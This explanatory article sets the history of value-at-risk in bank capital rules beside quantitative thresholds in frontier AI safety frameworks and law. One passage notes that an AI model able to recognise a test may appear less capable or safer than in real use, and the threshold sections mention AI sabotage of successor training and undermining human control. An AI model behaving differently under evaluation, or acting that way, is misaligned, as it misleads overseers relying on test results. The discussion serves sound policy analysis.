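# What the history of value-at-risk in bank regulation teaches about quantitative AI risk thresholds

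## What is value-at-risk, and how does it resemble an AI risk threshold?

Value-at-risk (VaR) estimates how much money a collection of investments could lose over a short period if price movements are bad but not extreme. A bank with a one-day VaR of $10 million at the 99% level can expect to lose more than $10 million on about one trading day in a hundred. *Risk Measurement* (Linsmeier and Pearson, 1996) dates VaR's first use by major financial firms to the late 1980s. From 1996, an international agreement let large banks use their own VaR models to calculate how much capital they needed.

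Developers of the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, now work under limits similar to those in banking. They test their own models for dangerous abilities, and if a result is bad enough, they are supposed to strengthen safeguards or delay release. These limits are a few years old, while the banking rules have been used, found to fail and repaired over thirty years. Whether that history applies to AI depends on how alike the two systems are, and judging that requires some knowledge of banking.

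### Why banks need capital

A bank takes deposits and lends most of the money out. Its loans and securities are its assets, and its debts to depositors and other lenders are its liabilities. Its capital, the owners' stake, is its assets minus its liabilities. A bank with $100 of assets and $92 of liabilities has $8 of capital. If it loses $5 on bad loans, its capital falls to $3 and it can still pay everyone. If it loses $10, it owes more than it owns and is insolvent.

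Capital is a source of funding, and a bank can lend it out like any other. *Bank capital and liquidity*, a Bank of England primer by Farag, Harland and Nixon, therefore calls it misleading to say that banks "hold" capital, as if it were cash in a vault. Unlike other funding, capital does not have to be repaid, so it can shrink without putting the bank in default. This lets it cover unexpected losses. A bank that lends £1 to each of 100 people and expects five to default can recover that loss by charging a little over 5% interest. If fifteen default, capital covers the additional loss.

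Regulators, rather than owners, decide how much capital a bank must hold because other people pay when a bank fails. Governments insure deposits, and central banks lend to institutions that cannot borrow elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *Bank Capital Requirements* (2026) describes capital as making owners bear losses before this public safety net does. But capital requirements also constrain lending. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2026) weighs more expensive borrowing against rarer and milder crises and arrives at a benchmark of about 13% of risk-weighted assets for the British banking system as a whole.

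Risk-weighted assets are a bank's exposures after regulators have scaled each one by its riskiness. If a US Treasury bond and a subprime mortgage required the same capital, a bank would have a reason to prefer the mortgage, which is much riskier but yields more. With risk weights, a $100 loan weighted at 100% counts as $100, and the same loan weighted at 50% counts as $50. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision's *Calculation of minimum risk-based capital requirements* sets the international minimum for total capital at 8% of the weighted sum, so the first loan requires $8 and the second $4. Much of the later history follows from this link between measured risk and required capital.

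Banks also own a trading portfolio of shares, bonds, currencies and derivatives (contracts whose value depends on some other price) that they buy and sell in the markets. VaR is a tool for this portfolio, which regulators call the trading book. Regulators set the capital banks must hold against it mainly by market risk, the danger that prices move against the bank. Hendricks and Hirtle (1997), in *Bank Capital Requirements for Market Risk*, point out that banks revalue these positions every day at market prices, which makes their risk more visible and easier to measure than the risk in a loan.

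### The definition, and an example

To state a VaR, someone has to choose a holding period and a probability. Let L be the portfolio's loss over the holding period, with a profit counting as a negative loss. Then the VaR at confidence level α is the smallest amount ℓ for which

P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α.

Value-at-risk is the α-quantile of a portfolio's loss distribution. At α = 99%, the portfolio's loss should exceed the value-at-risk with a probability of only 1%.

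Now take a $100 million portfolio whose daily returns follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1%. One standard deviation is then $1 million. A normally distributed quantity falls more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean 1% of the time, so

one-day 99% VaR = 2.33 × 1% × $100 million = $2.33 million.

For ten days, the usual shortcut is the square-root-of-time rule. If each day's return is independent of the others, the variances add up. Ten days have ten times the variance of one day, and so √10 ≈ 3.16 times the standard deviation:

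ten-day 99% VaR = √10 × $2.33 million ≈ $7.4 million.

Under the 1996 rules, a bank whose value-at-risk stayed at this level would have had to hold at least three times that amount in capital, or about $22 million.

The arithmetic is easy because of simplifying assumptions. The assumptions are that daily returns are normally distributed with an average of zero and a constant standard deviation, that each day's return is independent of the last, and that the bank keeps the same positions for all ten days, which an active trading desk would not do. The 1% standard deviation is itself an estimate from past prices.

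Normality is the weakest of these assumptions, because VaR concerns the tail of the distribution and real market returns have fatter tails than a normal distribution. Hendricks (1996), in *Evaluation of Value-at-Risk Models Using Historical Data*, tested twelve versions of VaR on 1,000 random currency portfolios with data from 1983 to 1994. Eleven of the twelve 99% measures covered only 98.2% to 98.8% of outcomes on average. At 98.2% coverage, losses exceed VaR on 1.8 days per hundred, instead of the one day the model implied.

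The choice of probability is a convention. Linsmeier and Pearson found J.P. Morgan using 5% and the oil company Mobil using 0.3%, and they remark that theory offers little guidance. VaR is also not the most a firm can lose, which by their account is everything. VaR does not measure the size of losses beyond the cut-off, which is why regulators later turned to expected shortfall, the average of those losses.

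### Three ways to compute it

A real bank has to construct the loss distribution that the example took as given, and there are three standard methods. *Measuring Traded Market Risk* (1997), a Reserve Bank of Australia discussion paper, applies all three to a tiny portfolio of 100,000 Japanese yen owned and 10,000 US dollars owed, valued in Australian dollars, using 250 days of exchange rates.

The variance-covariance method extends the worked example's calculation to several market prices. The modeller estimates how much each price varies and how the prices move together, works out how sensitive the portfolio is to each, and combines these into one standard deviation. For the yen and dollar positions this comes to 46.21 Australian dollars, and multiplying by 2.33 gives a 99% VaR of about 108. The modeller still has to decide how much history to use (Hendricks tried windows from 50 days to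 1,250) and whether recent days should count for more than old ones. The method handles options poorly because it replaces them with positions whose value moves in proportion to the underlying price, which an option's value does not.

Historical simulation uses actual past price changes instead of a bell curve. The modeller applies each past day's price changes to today's portfolio and sorts the resulting profits and losses. The 99% VaR is the loss that only 1% of those days exceed, here about 102 Australian dollars. With 250 days of data, the two or three worst days determine the result. A short window of data makes the figure jump when a bad day enters or leaves it, while a long one can fill the sample with market conditions that have since passed. In Hendricks's test, the 1,250-day version was the only one of the twelve to reach 99% coverage. A crisis outside the window has no effect on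 the result, however long the window is.

In Monte Carlo simulation, the modeller chooses a probability distribution for changes in market prices, draws thousands of random changes from it, and revalues the portfolio for each draw. The method allows for events that have never happened and handles options well. It also relies most on judgement, because the modeller picks both the distribution and its parameters. The Australian paper uses a fat-tailed t-distribution with 50,000 draws and gets 356 Australian dollars, more than three times the result from either of the other two methods. Fat tails explain only a little of that gap, since a t-distribution of the stated shape with the same variance would give about 120 dollars. Some other feature of the simulation must account for the rest.

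Hendricks's study is therefore a better guide than the 356 to how far reasonable models disagree. He found that it was not uncommon for two approaches to differ by 30% to 50% for the same portfolio on the same day, and no approach came out best on all nine of his criteria. A bank that wanted a lower figure could have found one without cheating, by choosing among defensible methods.

### Three kinds of AI threshold

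A frontier safety framework is a developer's policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable AI models. It centres on thresholds, set in advance, for when the developer must investigate further or take further action. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, distinguishes three main types of threshold.

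A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. A law might, for instance, require safety tests for every model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Computation is easy to measure, and more of it has tended to produce more capable models, but better algorithms can produce a dangerous model with less computation. The Forum recommends compute thresholds only as a first filter.

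A capability threshold is a described level of ability, such as the Forum's example of a system that can give clear instructions for synthesising a highly lethal and transmissible pathogen. This is the most common type of threshold in current frameworks, but it is still a proxy for risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) argues that a capability shows that harm is possible but not how likely it is, which also depends on who has access to the model and what they want to do with it.

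A risk threshold directly limits the probability and severity of harm. Established examples come from other industries. Ziosi and colleagues report that in US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. An AI version might forbid releasing a model with more than a one in 10,000 chance per year of causing 1,000 deaths. The Forum considers risk thresholds the most direct of the three and, for now, the hardest to apply, because nobody has a reliable way to estimate the probability.

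Of the AI thresholds, the risk threshold is closest in form to VaR. Both describe a point on a curve that gives the probability of a loss larger than any stated size. VaR fixes the probability at 1% and solves for the loss, while a risk threshold fixes the harm and caps the probability. In practice, though, obligations in AI depend on capability thresholds, as obligations in banking depended on VaR. Compute thresholds are more like the leverage ratio, which requires capital against a bank's total assets regardless of their risk. Regulators keep that ratio as a backstop in case the risk weights are wrong.

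### What the two systems share

In both systems, the regulated firm measures its own risk. The bank builds and runs the VaR model, and the supervisor approves the model and reviews the results. The AI developer designs or commissions the tests of its own model and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. Both systems rely on the firm for much the same reason, which is that it has the data, staff and detailed knowledge. Hendricks and Hirtle expected banks' own models to track true risk more closely than any uniform regulatory formula could.

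A high reading then costs the firm something. For a bank the cost is money, because a higher VaR means more capital behind the same trades. For a developer it is money and time: stronger security, more safeguards, perhaps a release that comes months late while competitors go ahead. Either firm gains from a low reading, then, and either has honest choices to make that affect it. The bank chooses a data window and a distribution. The developer chooses which tests to run and how much effort to put into elicitation, the work of bringing out a model's full ability. (Neither has only this one motive. A bank that fools itself about its risk can lose its own money, and Hendricks and Hirtle counted on that to keep the models honest.)

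A bank's capital requirement rises smoothly with its VaR, so a slightly higher reading costs the bank slightly more. With an AI capability threshold, no new requirements apply until the developer judges that the model has crossed it, and then they all apply at once. Banks should therefore be about equally tempted to understate their risk at any level of VaR, while AI developers should be tempted to understate a model's capabilities mainly when it is near the threshold.

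### Where they differ

The largest difference between VaR and an AI risk threshold is how much evidence there is to test them. A trading desk has a profit or loss every day, about 250 a year, so a bank that reports a 99% VaR should see losses larger than that figure on two or three days a year. If it sees ten, the model is probably wrong. AI catastrophes have no such record, and the Forum names the lack of historical data as a main obstacle to risk thresholds. Banking offers little help with this problem, because its regulators deliberately avoided relying on estimates of very rare losses. Hendricks and Hirtle explain that supervisors could have demanded VaR at the 99.999% level, a daily loss expected once in 100,000 trading days, or 400 years. No one could have checked such a figure, and in their view it would have brought only "a false sense of precision". Instead, supervisors took a VaR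 figure that could be checked and multiplied it by three. An annual limit of one in 10,000 on the chance of an AI disaster concerns a far rarer event than that 400-year loss.

Capital also serves a different purpose from an AI safeguard. It may discourage some risk-taking by making it expensive, but its main purpose is to absorb losses after they happen so that the bank can keep operating, and extra capital can make up for a VaR that was somewhat too low. An AI safeguard against a lethal pathogen has to prevent the harm, since money can't undo deaths. This rules out the regulators' simplest remedy for a doubtful model, which is to multiply the capital requirement by a number such as three, because there is no obvious sense in which a developer could triple a safeguard.

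Finally, an AI model, unlike a portfolio, may react to being measured. Traders may rearrange their positions to suit the VaR model, but the bonds themselves do not behave differently when someone computes their VaR. An AI model that can recognise a test may act more safely or appear less able than it would in ordinary use. The measured risk would then be too low, even if everyone at the developer had measured in good faith.

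## How did banks' own models come to set their capital requirements?

The first international capital rules, the 1988 Basel Accord, did not use banks' own estimates of risk. They sorted a bank's assets into classes and gave each class a fixed weight for credit risk, the risk that a borrower does not repay. The Accord was agreed by the Basel Committee, a standing group of bank supervisors from the large industrial countries. The Committee cannot make law, so its members write its standards into their national rules. In the American version, according to Hendricks and Hirtle, the capital requirement for securities in a trading portfolio ranged from zero for government bonds to 8% of book value for corporate bonds and shares.

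Fixed weights are easy to apply and check, but the Accord's weights did not reflect market risk. When interest rates rise by one percentage point, a thirty-year government bond can lose a tenth of its price even if nobody doubts that the government will pay, and the Accord required no capital against that loss. It also gave no credit for hedging. A bank with $100 million of shares needed $8 million of capital, even if it had protected itself by selling short a nearly identical set of shares.

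### J.P. Morgan's daily report

Large banks were meanwhile developing their own measures of trading risk. By the late 1980s, J.P. Morgan had a firm-wide system. Each day, its trading units e-mailed in how much their positions would gain or lose if each of several hundred market prices moved. A central group combined these sensitivities with estimates of how the prices varied together (the variance-covariance method) to calculate one VaR for the bank. From 1990, the bank reported this figure with the day's profit and loss at a 4:15 p.m. treasury meeting and then to the chairman, Dennis Weatherstone. It also replaced a cumbersome set of limits on the face value of positions with limits on its traders' VaR.

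J.P. Morgan then released the method for free under the name RiskMetrics. Some accounts date the release to 1992, but RiskMetrics (2001), a history by the company that later took over the work, puts it in October 1994, and writers of the mid-1990s agree. The first release was a fifty-page technical document and a free data set of volatilities and correlations for about twenty markets. Little in it was new to specialists, but it gave any bank or supervisor a common method and the data to run it. By 2001 the company had distributed about 100,000 printed copies. It had also concluded by then that a single risk statistic from a single model was inadequate. Capital rules built on such a statistic had come fully into force three years earlier.

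### The 1993 proposal and the banks' objections

The Basel Committee's first attempt at a market risk rule set capital charges without using banks' own models. *Supervisory Treatment of Market Risks* (27 April 1993) proposed charges on open positions in debt securities, shares and foreign currencies. An open position is the part of a holding that no opposite position offsets. For securities, the bank would add up two standard charges, one for general market risk, such as a rise in interest rates across the economy, and one for specific risk, which comes from news about a single issuer.

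Nearly all the banks and firms that commented accepted that market risk should require capital, but they objected to how it would be measured. According to the Basel Committee's *Proposal to issue a Supplement to the Basle Capital Accord* (1995), banks argued that their own models were far more accurate, that running two systems side by side would be wasteful, and that the standard method gave too little credit for diversification.

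That last complaint involved a lot of money. BankAmerica reported an average one-day VaR of $42 million for 1996, assuming that its broad types of risk (interest rates, currencies and so on) all produced losses at the same time. Hendricks and Hirtle note that the figure was $18 million if those risks were uncorrelated. A method that adds up separate charges makes the first assumption. If the risks are in fact uncorrelated, it requires the bank to hold more than twice the capital its risk would justify.

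The Committee took the criticism seriously, partly because it feared that banks would have less reason to improve their own models if they had to meet a crude standard regardless of what those models showed.

### Fifteen banks, one portfolio

In the second half of 1994, before it changed course, the Committee gave fifteen large banks the same portfolio of about 350 positions and asked each for a ten-day 99% VaR as of the same date. The banks also valued four variants, balanced and unbalanced, with and without options. The Basel Committee's *An internal model-based approach to market risk capital requirements* (1995) describes the raw answers as "quite disparate". Some of the spread came from ambiguities in how to enter the portfolio and from differences in how finely banks treated options. Once the Committee allowed for both, slightly over half of the answers fell into a reasonably close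 range.

Nearly half did not, although every bank used the same positions, date, holding period and probability. The results depended on how much price history a bank used, how it combined different types of risk, and how finely it modelled interest rates and options. The choice between historical simulation and the variance-covariance method made no systematic difference.

The Committee found these results "sufficiently reassuring", which seems generous, but it used them to narrow the choices that had caused the spread. In April 1995 it proposed to accept banks' models within set limits. After another round of comments, it relaxed some of those limits in the final Market Risk Amendment of January 1996.

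| | Banks' practice around 1994 | April 1995 proposal | January 1996 Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level | 90% to 99% | 99% | 99% |
| Holding period | Often one day | Ten trading days | Ten trading days |
| Price history | A few months to several years | At least one year, perhaps with a second, shorter window as well | At least one year |
| Combining types of risk | More than half of the test banks added them up | Add them up | Use the bank's own correlations, if the supervisor accepts them |
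| Multiplier | None required | At least 3 | At least 3 |

The ten-day period reflected the fact that banks cannot sell quickly in some markets. It also suited options, whose losses can grow faster than the price movement that causes them. Multiplying a one-day figure by √10 may therefore give too low a result for options, but the Amendment let banks do this for a transitional period.

The 1995 proposal required banks to add up their figures for different types of risk, as most of the test banks already did. When American regulators put the same rule out for comment, respondents strongly opposed it. They may not have been the same banks, and they were right that simple addition tends to overstate total risk. That caution is harmless in an internal report, but in a capital rule it makes banks hold more capital, which is expensive.

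### The 1996 formula

The Basel Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) sets the capital requirement at the higher of two amounts. Let VaRₜ be the ten-day 99% VaR that a bank calculates on day t, and let m be its multiplier. The requirement on day t is then

Cₜ = max[ VaRₜ₋₁ , m × (VaRₜ₋₁ + VaRₜ₋₂ + … + VaRₜ₋₆₀) / 60 ], with m ≥ 3.

For the $100 million portfolio with a steady ten-day VaR of about $7.4 million, the second amount is the larger and comes to about $22 million. Had the portfolio consisted entirely of shares, the 1988 rules would have required $8 million. Now suppose the bank hedges until the portfolio's daily standard deviation falls from 1% to 0.1%. The VaR-based requirement drops to $2.2 million, while the old charge on the shares would have stayed at $8 million. (A bank whose model did not capture specific risk paid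 a separate charge for it under the new rules.)

The sixty-day average steadies the requirement but makes it slow to reflect a change in risk. Yesterday's VaR sets the requirement only when it is more than three times the average, which Hendricks and Hirtle expected to happen rarely, if ever. If the portfolio's VaR doubled overnight to $14.7 million and stayed there, the requirement would still be based on the average. Required capital would rise by less than $0.4 million a day and reach $44 million only after sixty trading days, or about three months.

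To combine this charge with the other capital rules, the Committee multiplied it by 12.5, the inverse of the 8% minimum capital ratio, and added the result to the bank's risk-weighted assets. The $22 million charge therefore counts as $275 million of risk-weighted assets.

### Why multiply by three?

Banks disliked the multiplier more than any other part of the package. They called it an ad hoc adjustment that sacrificed the accuracy regulators had wanted from models. Some argued that a bank that could prove its model right should have a multiplier of one. The Federal Register's *Risk-Based Capital Standards* (1996), which contains the final American rule, records that many respondents asked for a minimum of one. Most of them thought the regulators had not properly explained why it should be higher.

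Hendricks and Hirtle point out that even with a perfect model, losses will exceed the 99% ten-day VaR about once every four years, because a year has about 25 ten-day periods. A bank whose capital only equalled its VaR would lose all of its market risk capital that often, and other banks with similar positions might lose theirs at the same time. Regulators therefore required more capital than the VaR figure. They multiplied VaR instead of using a far stricter percentile because nobody could have verified such a percentile.

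This is a good argument for a multiplier above one, but not for one as high as three. If the model were correct and returns were normally distributed, a multiplier of 1.6 would be enough to reduce shortfalls from one every four years to one every 400 years. Most of the gap between 1.6 and three must therefore be insurance against the model being wrong. The Committee's own reasons fit this reading. It cited fat tails, abrupt changes in volatilities and correlations, trading within the day that end-of-day figures miss, exceptional events, and simplifications in how models value complex instruments.

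The banks were right that the multiplier of three was a judgement. Hendricks and Hirtle mention that some banks scaled their own VaR to a one-year horizon using the square-root-of-time rule, which multiplies a ten-day figure by √25 = 5. The same rule gives 2.5 for a quarter of a year, so three corresponds to a horizon within the range over which banks plan their capital. Comparisons with actual trading results and stress tests also suggested that three was adequate, but nobody derived it. The Basel Committee had conceded in 1995 that even if supervisors could quantify every weakness in the models, they would still have to decide how far to guard against rare events.

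The banks lost this argument and won most of the others. The Amendment dropped the second price window and let banks use their own correlations across types of risk, and the American regulators cited both changes as reasons why a multiplier of three was now appropriate. The second could be worth nearly as much as the multiplier. Three times BankAmerica's uncorrelated figure of $18 million is $54 million, not far above the $42 million that simple addition gives with no multiplier at all. (Correlations estimated from real data would usually put a bank somewhere between the two.)

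Banks had also warned that a multiplier of three might discourage them from using models. In December 1996 the Basel Committee (1996) reported estimates from several major banks' portfolios, which showed that models generally produced a lower capital charge than the standard method even with the multiplier. The Committee accepted this because it wanted to reward diversification and good modelling, and it kept the multiplier at three. Supervisors could raise it to as much as four for a bank whose losses exceeded its VaR too often.

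### Rules for the people who run the model

A bank also had to meet standards for how it managed risk. It needed a risk control unit that was independent of the traders and reported directly to senior management. Managers had to use the model to run the bank day to day, for example to set trading limits. The bank had to run stress tests, which estimate the losses from events such as the 1987 stock market crash, and act on any weakness they revealed. Auditors had to review the whole process regularly, at least once a year under the American rule.

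The collapse of Barings, a British bank, had just shown why the independent unit mattered. In February 1995, two months before the Committee proposed to accept internal models, Barings discovered that Nick Leeson, a trader in Singapore, had lost about $1.4 billion on unauthorised positions. A VaR model cannot measure positions that a trader hides, so somebody else has to report them.

Banks had to use the model in their daily management, which was supposed to align their incentives with the supervisor's. Hendricks and Hirtle reason that a bank that relies on its VaR to control its own traders also wants the figure to be accurate.

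This reasoning had a gap from the start, because the Committee did not require banks to use the same settings for capital as for internal management, and its rules sometimes prevented them from doing so. The standard daily version of RiskMetrics gave each day's price changes 94% of the weight of the following day's, so the average observation was about 17 trading days old. The Amendment required an average age of at least six months. A bank that used RiskMetrics to manage its traders therefore needed a second calculation for its supervisor, one that responded more slowly to recent price changes, and its managers had no commercial reason to care whether that second calculation was right. The Committee did recognize the general danger, writing in 1995 that a capital rule based on models must not create "a bias in favour of less rigorous assumptions".

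### The precommitment alternative

The US Federal Reserve had published another idea for discussion in 1995, the precommitment approach, under which supervisors would not have had to approve models. A bank would decide for itself how much capital to set aside for market risk, and would pay a penalty if its trading losses exceeded that amount. Setting aside more would lower the risk of a penalty but tie up capital. The bank could also use knowledge that no VaR model contained, such as how fast its traders could get out of a losing position.

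The scheme's weakness is that it fines a bank just after a large loss, when the bank is least able to pay. A bank close to failure might name a low figure and gamble, since the regulator cannot fine it once it has collapsed. The rules adopted in 1996 did not include the scheme. The New York Clearing House, an association of large banks, ran a pilot, and at the end of 1997 Hendricks and Hirtle still described the scheme as one of several approaches under discussion. It looks even worse as a model for AI, because a developer responsible for a catastrophe could not pay for the harm, and a fine it could never pay would add little deterrence.

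### What regulators gained and what they conceded

The American rule became mandatory on 1 January 1998 for banks whose trading positions exceeded $1 billion or equalled at least 10% of their assets. At the end of 1996 only seventeen commercial banks met either criterion, but they held nearly 98% of all trading positions at US commercial banks.

These banks' capital requirements now rose when a trading desk doubled its positions and fell when it hedged them away, unlike requirements under the fixed weights of 1988. The rules also made the banks' figures easier for supervisors to compare, because every bank had to use the same percentile and holding period. Published figures had no common percentile. In their annual reports for 1996, Bankers Trust gave an average one-day VaR of $39 million at the 99% level and J.P. Morgan gave $21 million at the 95% level. Under a normal distribution, J.P.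 Morgan's figure would be about $30 million at 99%, so a reader who took the two reports at face value would have overstated the difference between the banks. Even under the capital rules, banks could use different models, and the 1994 experiment had shown how much their results could differ at the same percentile and holding period.

Improvements in risk management are harder to document. Hendricks and Hirtle credit supervisors' interest in VaR with encouraging banks to spend more on their models and use them more. The standards also helped by giving the independent risk unit a legal footing inside the bank.

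Extra capital was a small part of the gain. Hendricks and Hirtle roughly estimate that the charge for general market risk would raise required capital by 1.5% to 7.5% at five large American banking companies. Lower charges for specific risk would offset some of that increase and might leave some banks with less required capital than before. For example, an investment-grade corporate bond in the trading book had carried a charge of 8%, and its standard charge for specific risk was now 1.6%.

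In return, regulators gave up control over how risk was measured. The Amendment did not prescribe a type of model, and it let each bank set its own correlations, subject to the supervisor's approval. Supervisors could inspect the formulas and the data, but Hendricks and Hirtle expected them to start from the bank's own audits and internal reviews. Hendricks and Hirtle also doubted that this work would require many new specialists, because examiners already reviewed the models banks used to price their trades.

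The American regulators conceded more than the Committee had. The Amendment kept the standard method as an option for banks without a suitable model, but the US agencies dropped it for general market risk because they thought a bank could measure its own portfolio most accurately. They may well have been right, but American supervisors no longer had a simple figure, calculated the same way for every bank, to compare with the model's result.

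### From trading to lending

Specific risk was the first test of whether models could go beyond everyday price movements, because it includes the chance that a company suddenly defaults. In 1995 the Basel Committee proposed that a bank could model this risk but must hold capital of at least half the standard charge. Banks then offered little evidence that their models captured the specific risk of debt securities, and the Committee kept this minimum. It was still not convinced in December 1996, but in September 1997 it replaced the minimum with a multiplier of four on modelled specific risk. The multiplier would fall to three once a bank could show that it measured defaults and other sudden events adequately.

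In June 2004, Basel II extended the use of internal models to ordinary lending, a much larger business than trading at most banks. Under its internal ratings-based approach, a bank with its supervisor's approval estimates the probability that each borrower will default within a year. In the advanced version, it also estimates how much the borrower would owe at default and what share of that debt the bank would lose. The bank then uses the Committee's formula to calculate its capital requirement from these estimates. Banks had less freedom than in the trading book because the Committee fixed the assumptions about how likely borrowers are to default together. But at banks that used the approach, internal estimates had largely replaced the fixed weights of 1988.

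Those estimates rest on much less evidence than a VaR does. A loan portfolio produces one default rate a year, while a trading desk produces about 250 daily results, and a bank may see only one or two deep recessions in all its data. Yet Basel II's formula aims to cover losses in all but one year in a thousand. In 1997 Hendricks and Hirtle gave a one-year horizon as an example of a standard too extreme to estimate reliably and verifiably. They were writing about trading portfolios, which have far better data than loan portfolios.

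## Which thresholds and numerical targets apply to frontier AI, or are proposed for it?

In 1996 the Basel Committee let banks measure their own risk, but it set the confidence level, the holding period and the minimum multiplier. Frontier AI developers choose most of the thresholds as well as the tests. California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that make large developers publish or justify their thresholds, and the two states also define how large a harm counts as catastrophic. None of the three sets a maximum probability for such a harm.

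### The developers' own thresholds

The developers' frameworks came before the laws. GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, describes them in its analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* as a foundation for the rules in all three places. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one, in September 2023.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has four capability thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses the lower one if it can significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use a known type of weapon with catastrophic potential. It crosses the higher one if it can replace the world-leading specialists, perhaps a few hundred people, whom a well-funded team would otherwise need to develop a new weapon as destructive as COVID-19. A third covers AI systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly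 carry out sabotage that makes a global catastrophe much more likely, for instance by manipulating how their successors are trained.

The fourth threshold, for automated research, is the only one that includes numbers. Anthropic treats it as crossed if its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" at a cost within a factor of five. Anthropic also treats it as crossed if AI progress doubles in speed, automation is plausibly a substantial cause, and the trend seems likely to accelerate further. Doubling means two years of normal progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each tripled in a normal year, effective computing power would grow ninefold that year, and 9 × 9 = 81-fold in a year at double speed.

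Crossing a threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. For each threshold, the policy lists the company's own plans separately from its recommendations for the whole industry. For automated research, Anthropic plans to log all critical development work and have AI search the logs for security threats, to run ambitious security projects, and to publish risk reports that at least one outsider reviews. Under the much stricter industry recommendations, a developer should make a strong argument that not even a team backed by a leading state could use or steal the model to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic writes that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to delay development only in certain situations, such as when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model.

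Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, learn of it afterwards. They must approve it only if the case for going ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway.

According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic declared the research threshold met on 10 November 2026, in an amendment to its share prospectus. The company based the decision on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was still working out the implications.

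OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. It tracks three kinds of ability that could lead to such harm (biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement) and sets a High and a Critical threshold for each. In biology, a model reaches the High threshold if it gives a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. It reaches the Critical threshold if it enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can complete the whole process of making one without human help.

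For the biological and cyber categories, a model rated High needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before release. A model rated Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting development until it has specified what those safeguards would be. Automated tests, with pass marks set in advance, indicate whether a model may have crossed a threshold. An internal Safety Advisory Group then weighs all the evidence and makes a recommendation, which OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject, with oversight from a board committee.

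OpenAI first applied the Critical level to a model in 2026. On 7 August, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. It confirmed the designation on 1 September in *Path to Astra* (2026). Two days later, in *Safety overview* (2026), it announced the release of GPT-6 Astra with stronger protections against harmful cyber activity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%. A high reading therefore placed a burden on OpenAI, as a high VaR does on a bank by raising its capital requirement, but OpenAI itself decided when its safeguards were sufficient.

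OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document from May 2026 for regulators in California and the EU, defines severe harm as more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage from a single incident. That is at least forty times fewer deaths than the "thousands" in the first document, and the gap in money is wider still. Yet the top two tiers for cyberattacks and biological weapons repeat the first document's High and Critical thresholds almost word for word. OpenAI cannot have derived the same thresholds from both definitions of harm, and it may not have derived them from either. It says the tiers quantify what a model can do, but the only figure in their wording is the year 2021. OpenAI also commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds "acceptable levels", but doesn't specify a level.

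Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, calls its thresholds critical capability levels. The third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) sets levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and the acceleration or automation of AI research, and takes an exploratory approach to models that might undermine human control. A model reaches the weapons level if it helps people with low or medium resources enough to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Expected harm is probability multiplied by severity, so this wording comes closer to a risk threshold than that of the other two companies, although Google publishes no figure. Google DeepMind runs tests meant to warn it before a model reaches a level. Once a model has reached one, the company writes a safety case (a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable), which an internal governance body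 must approve before general release.

Even the thresholds that contain numbers are hard to compare. Anthropic's research threshold is twice the pace of progress without significant help from AI. One version of OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement is a fivefold speed-up over 2024 that lasts several months, so that a new generation of models might take four weeks to develop. A company moving at three times its old pace could be over Anthropic's threshold and under OpenAI's. In biology, OpenAI compares a model with the tools of 2021, while Anthropic's threshold for new weapons assumes a world with the best AI models of 2023, so a reader can't tell from the wording which company would act first.

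### Thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The developer counts the operations and must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing this threshold or learning that it will.

A common approximation for the number of operations is six times the number of parameters (the adjustable values inside the model) times the number of tokens (the word fragments in its training data). Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

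6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵.

That puts it above the European threshold but below California's threshold of 10²⁶. Anyone who knows those two facts about a model can repeat the calculation, whereas no threshold in the developers' frameworks can be checked this way. The calculation does not measure whether the model can help make a weapon.

A developer whose model exceeds the European threshold must evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission's AI Office supervises compliance. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

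The Act does not specify how much risk is too much. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, published in July 2025, but the Code leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable. For each type of systemic risk, a signatory normally defines its own risk tiers, much as if each bank chose and justified its own confidence level for value-at-risk. The tiers must be measurable and refer to the model's capabilities, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. They may, but need not, include estimates of probability. The signatory then explains why its tiers keep risk acceptable, allows a safety margin, and goes ahead only if it judges the risk acceptable.

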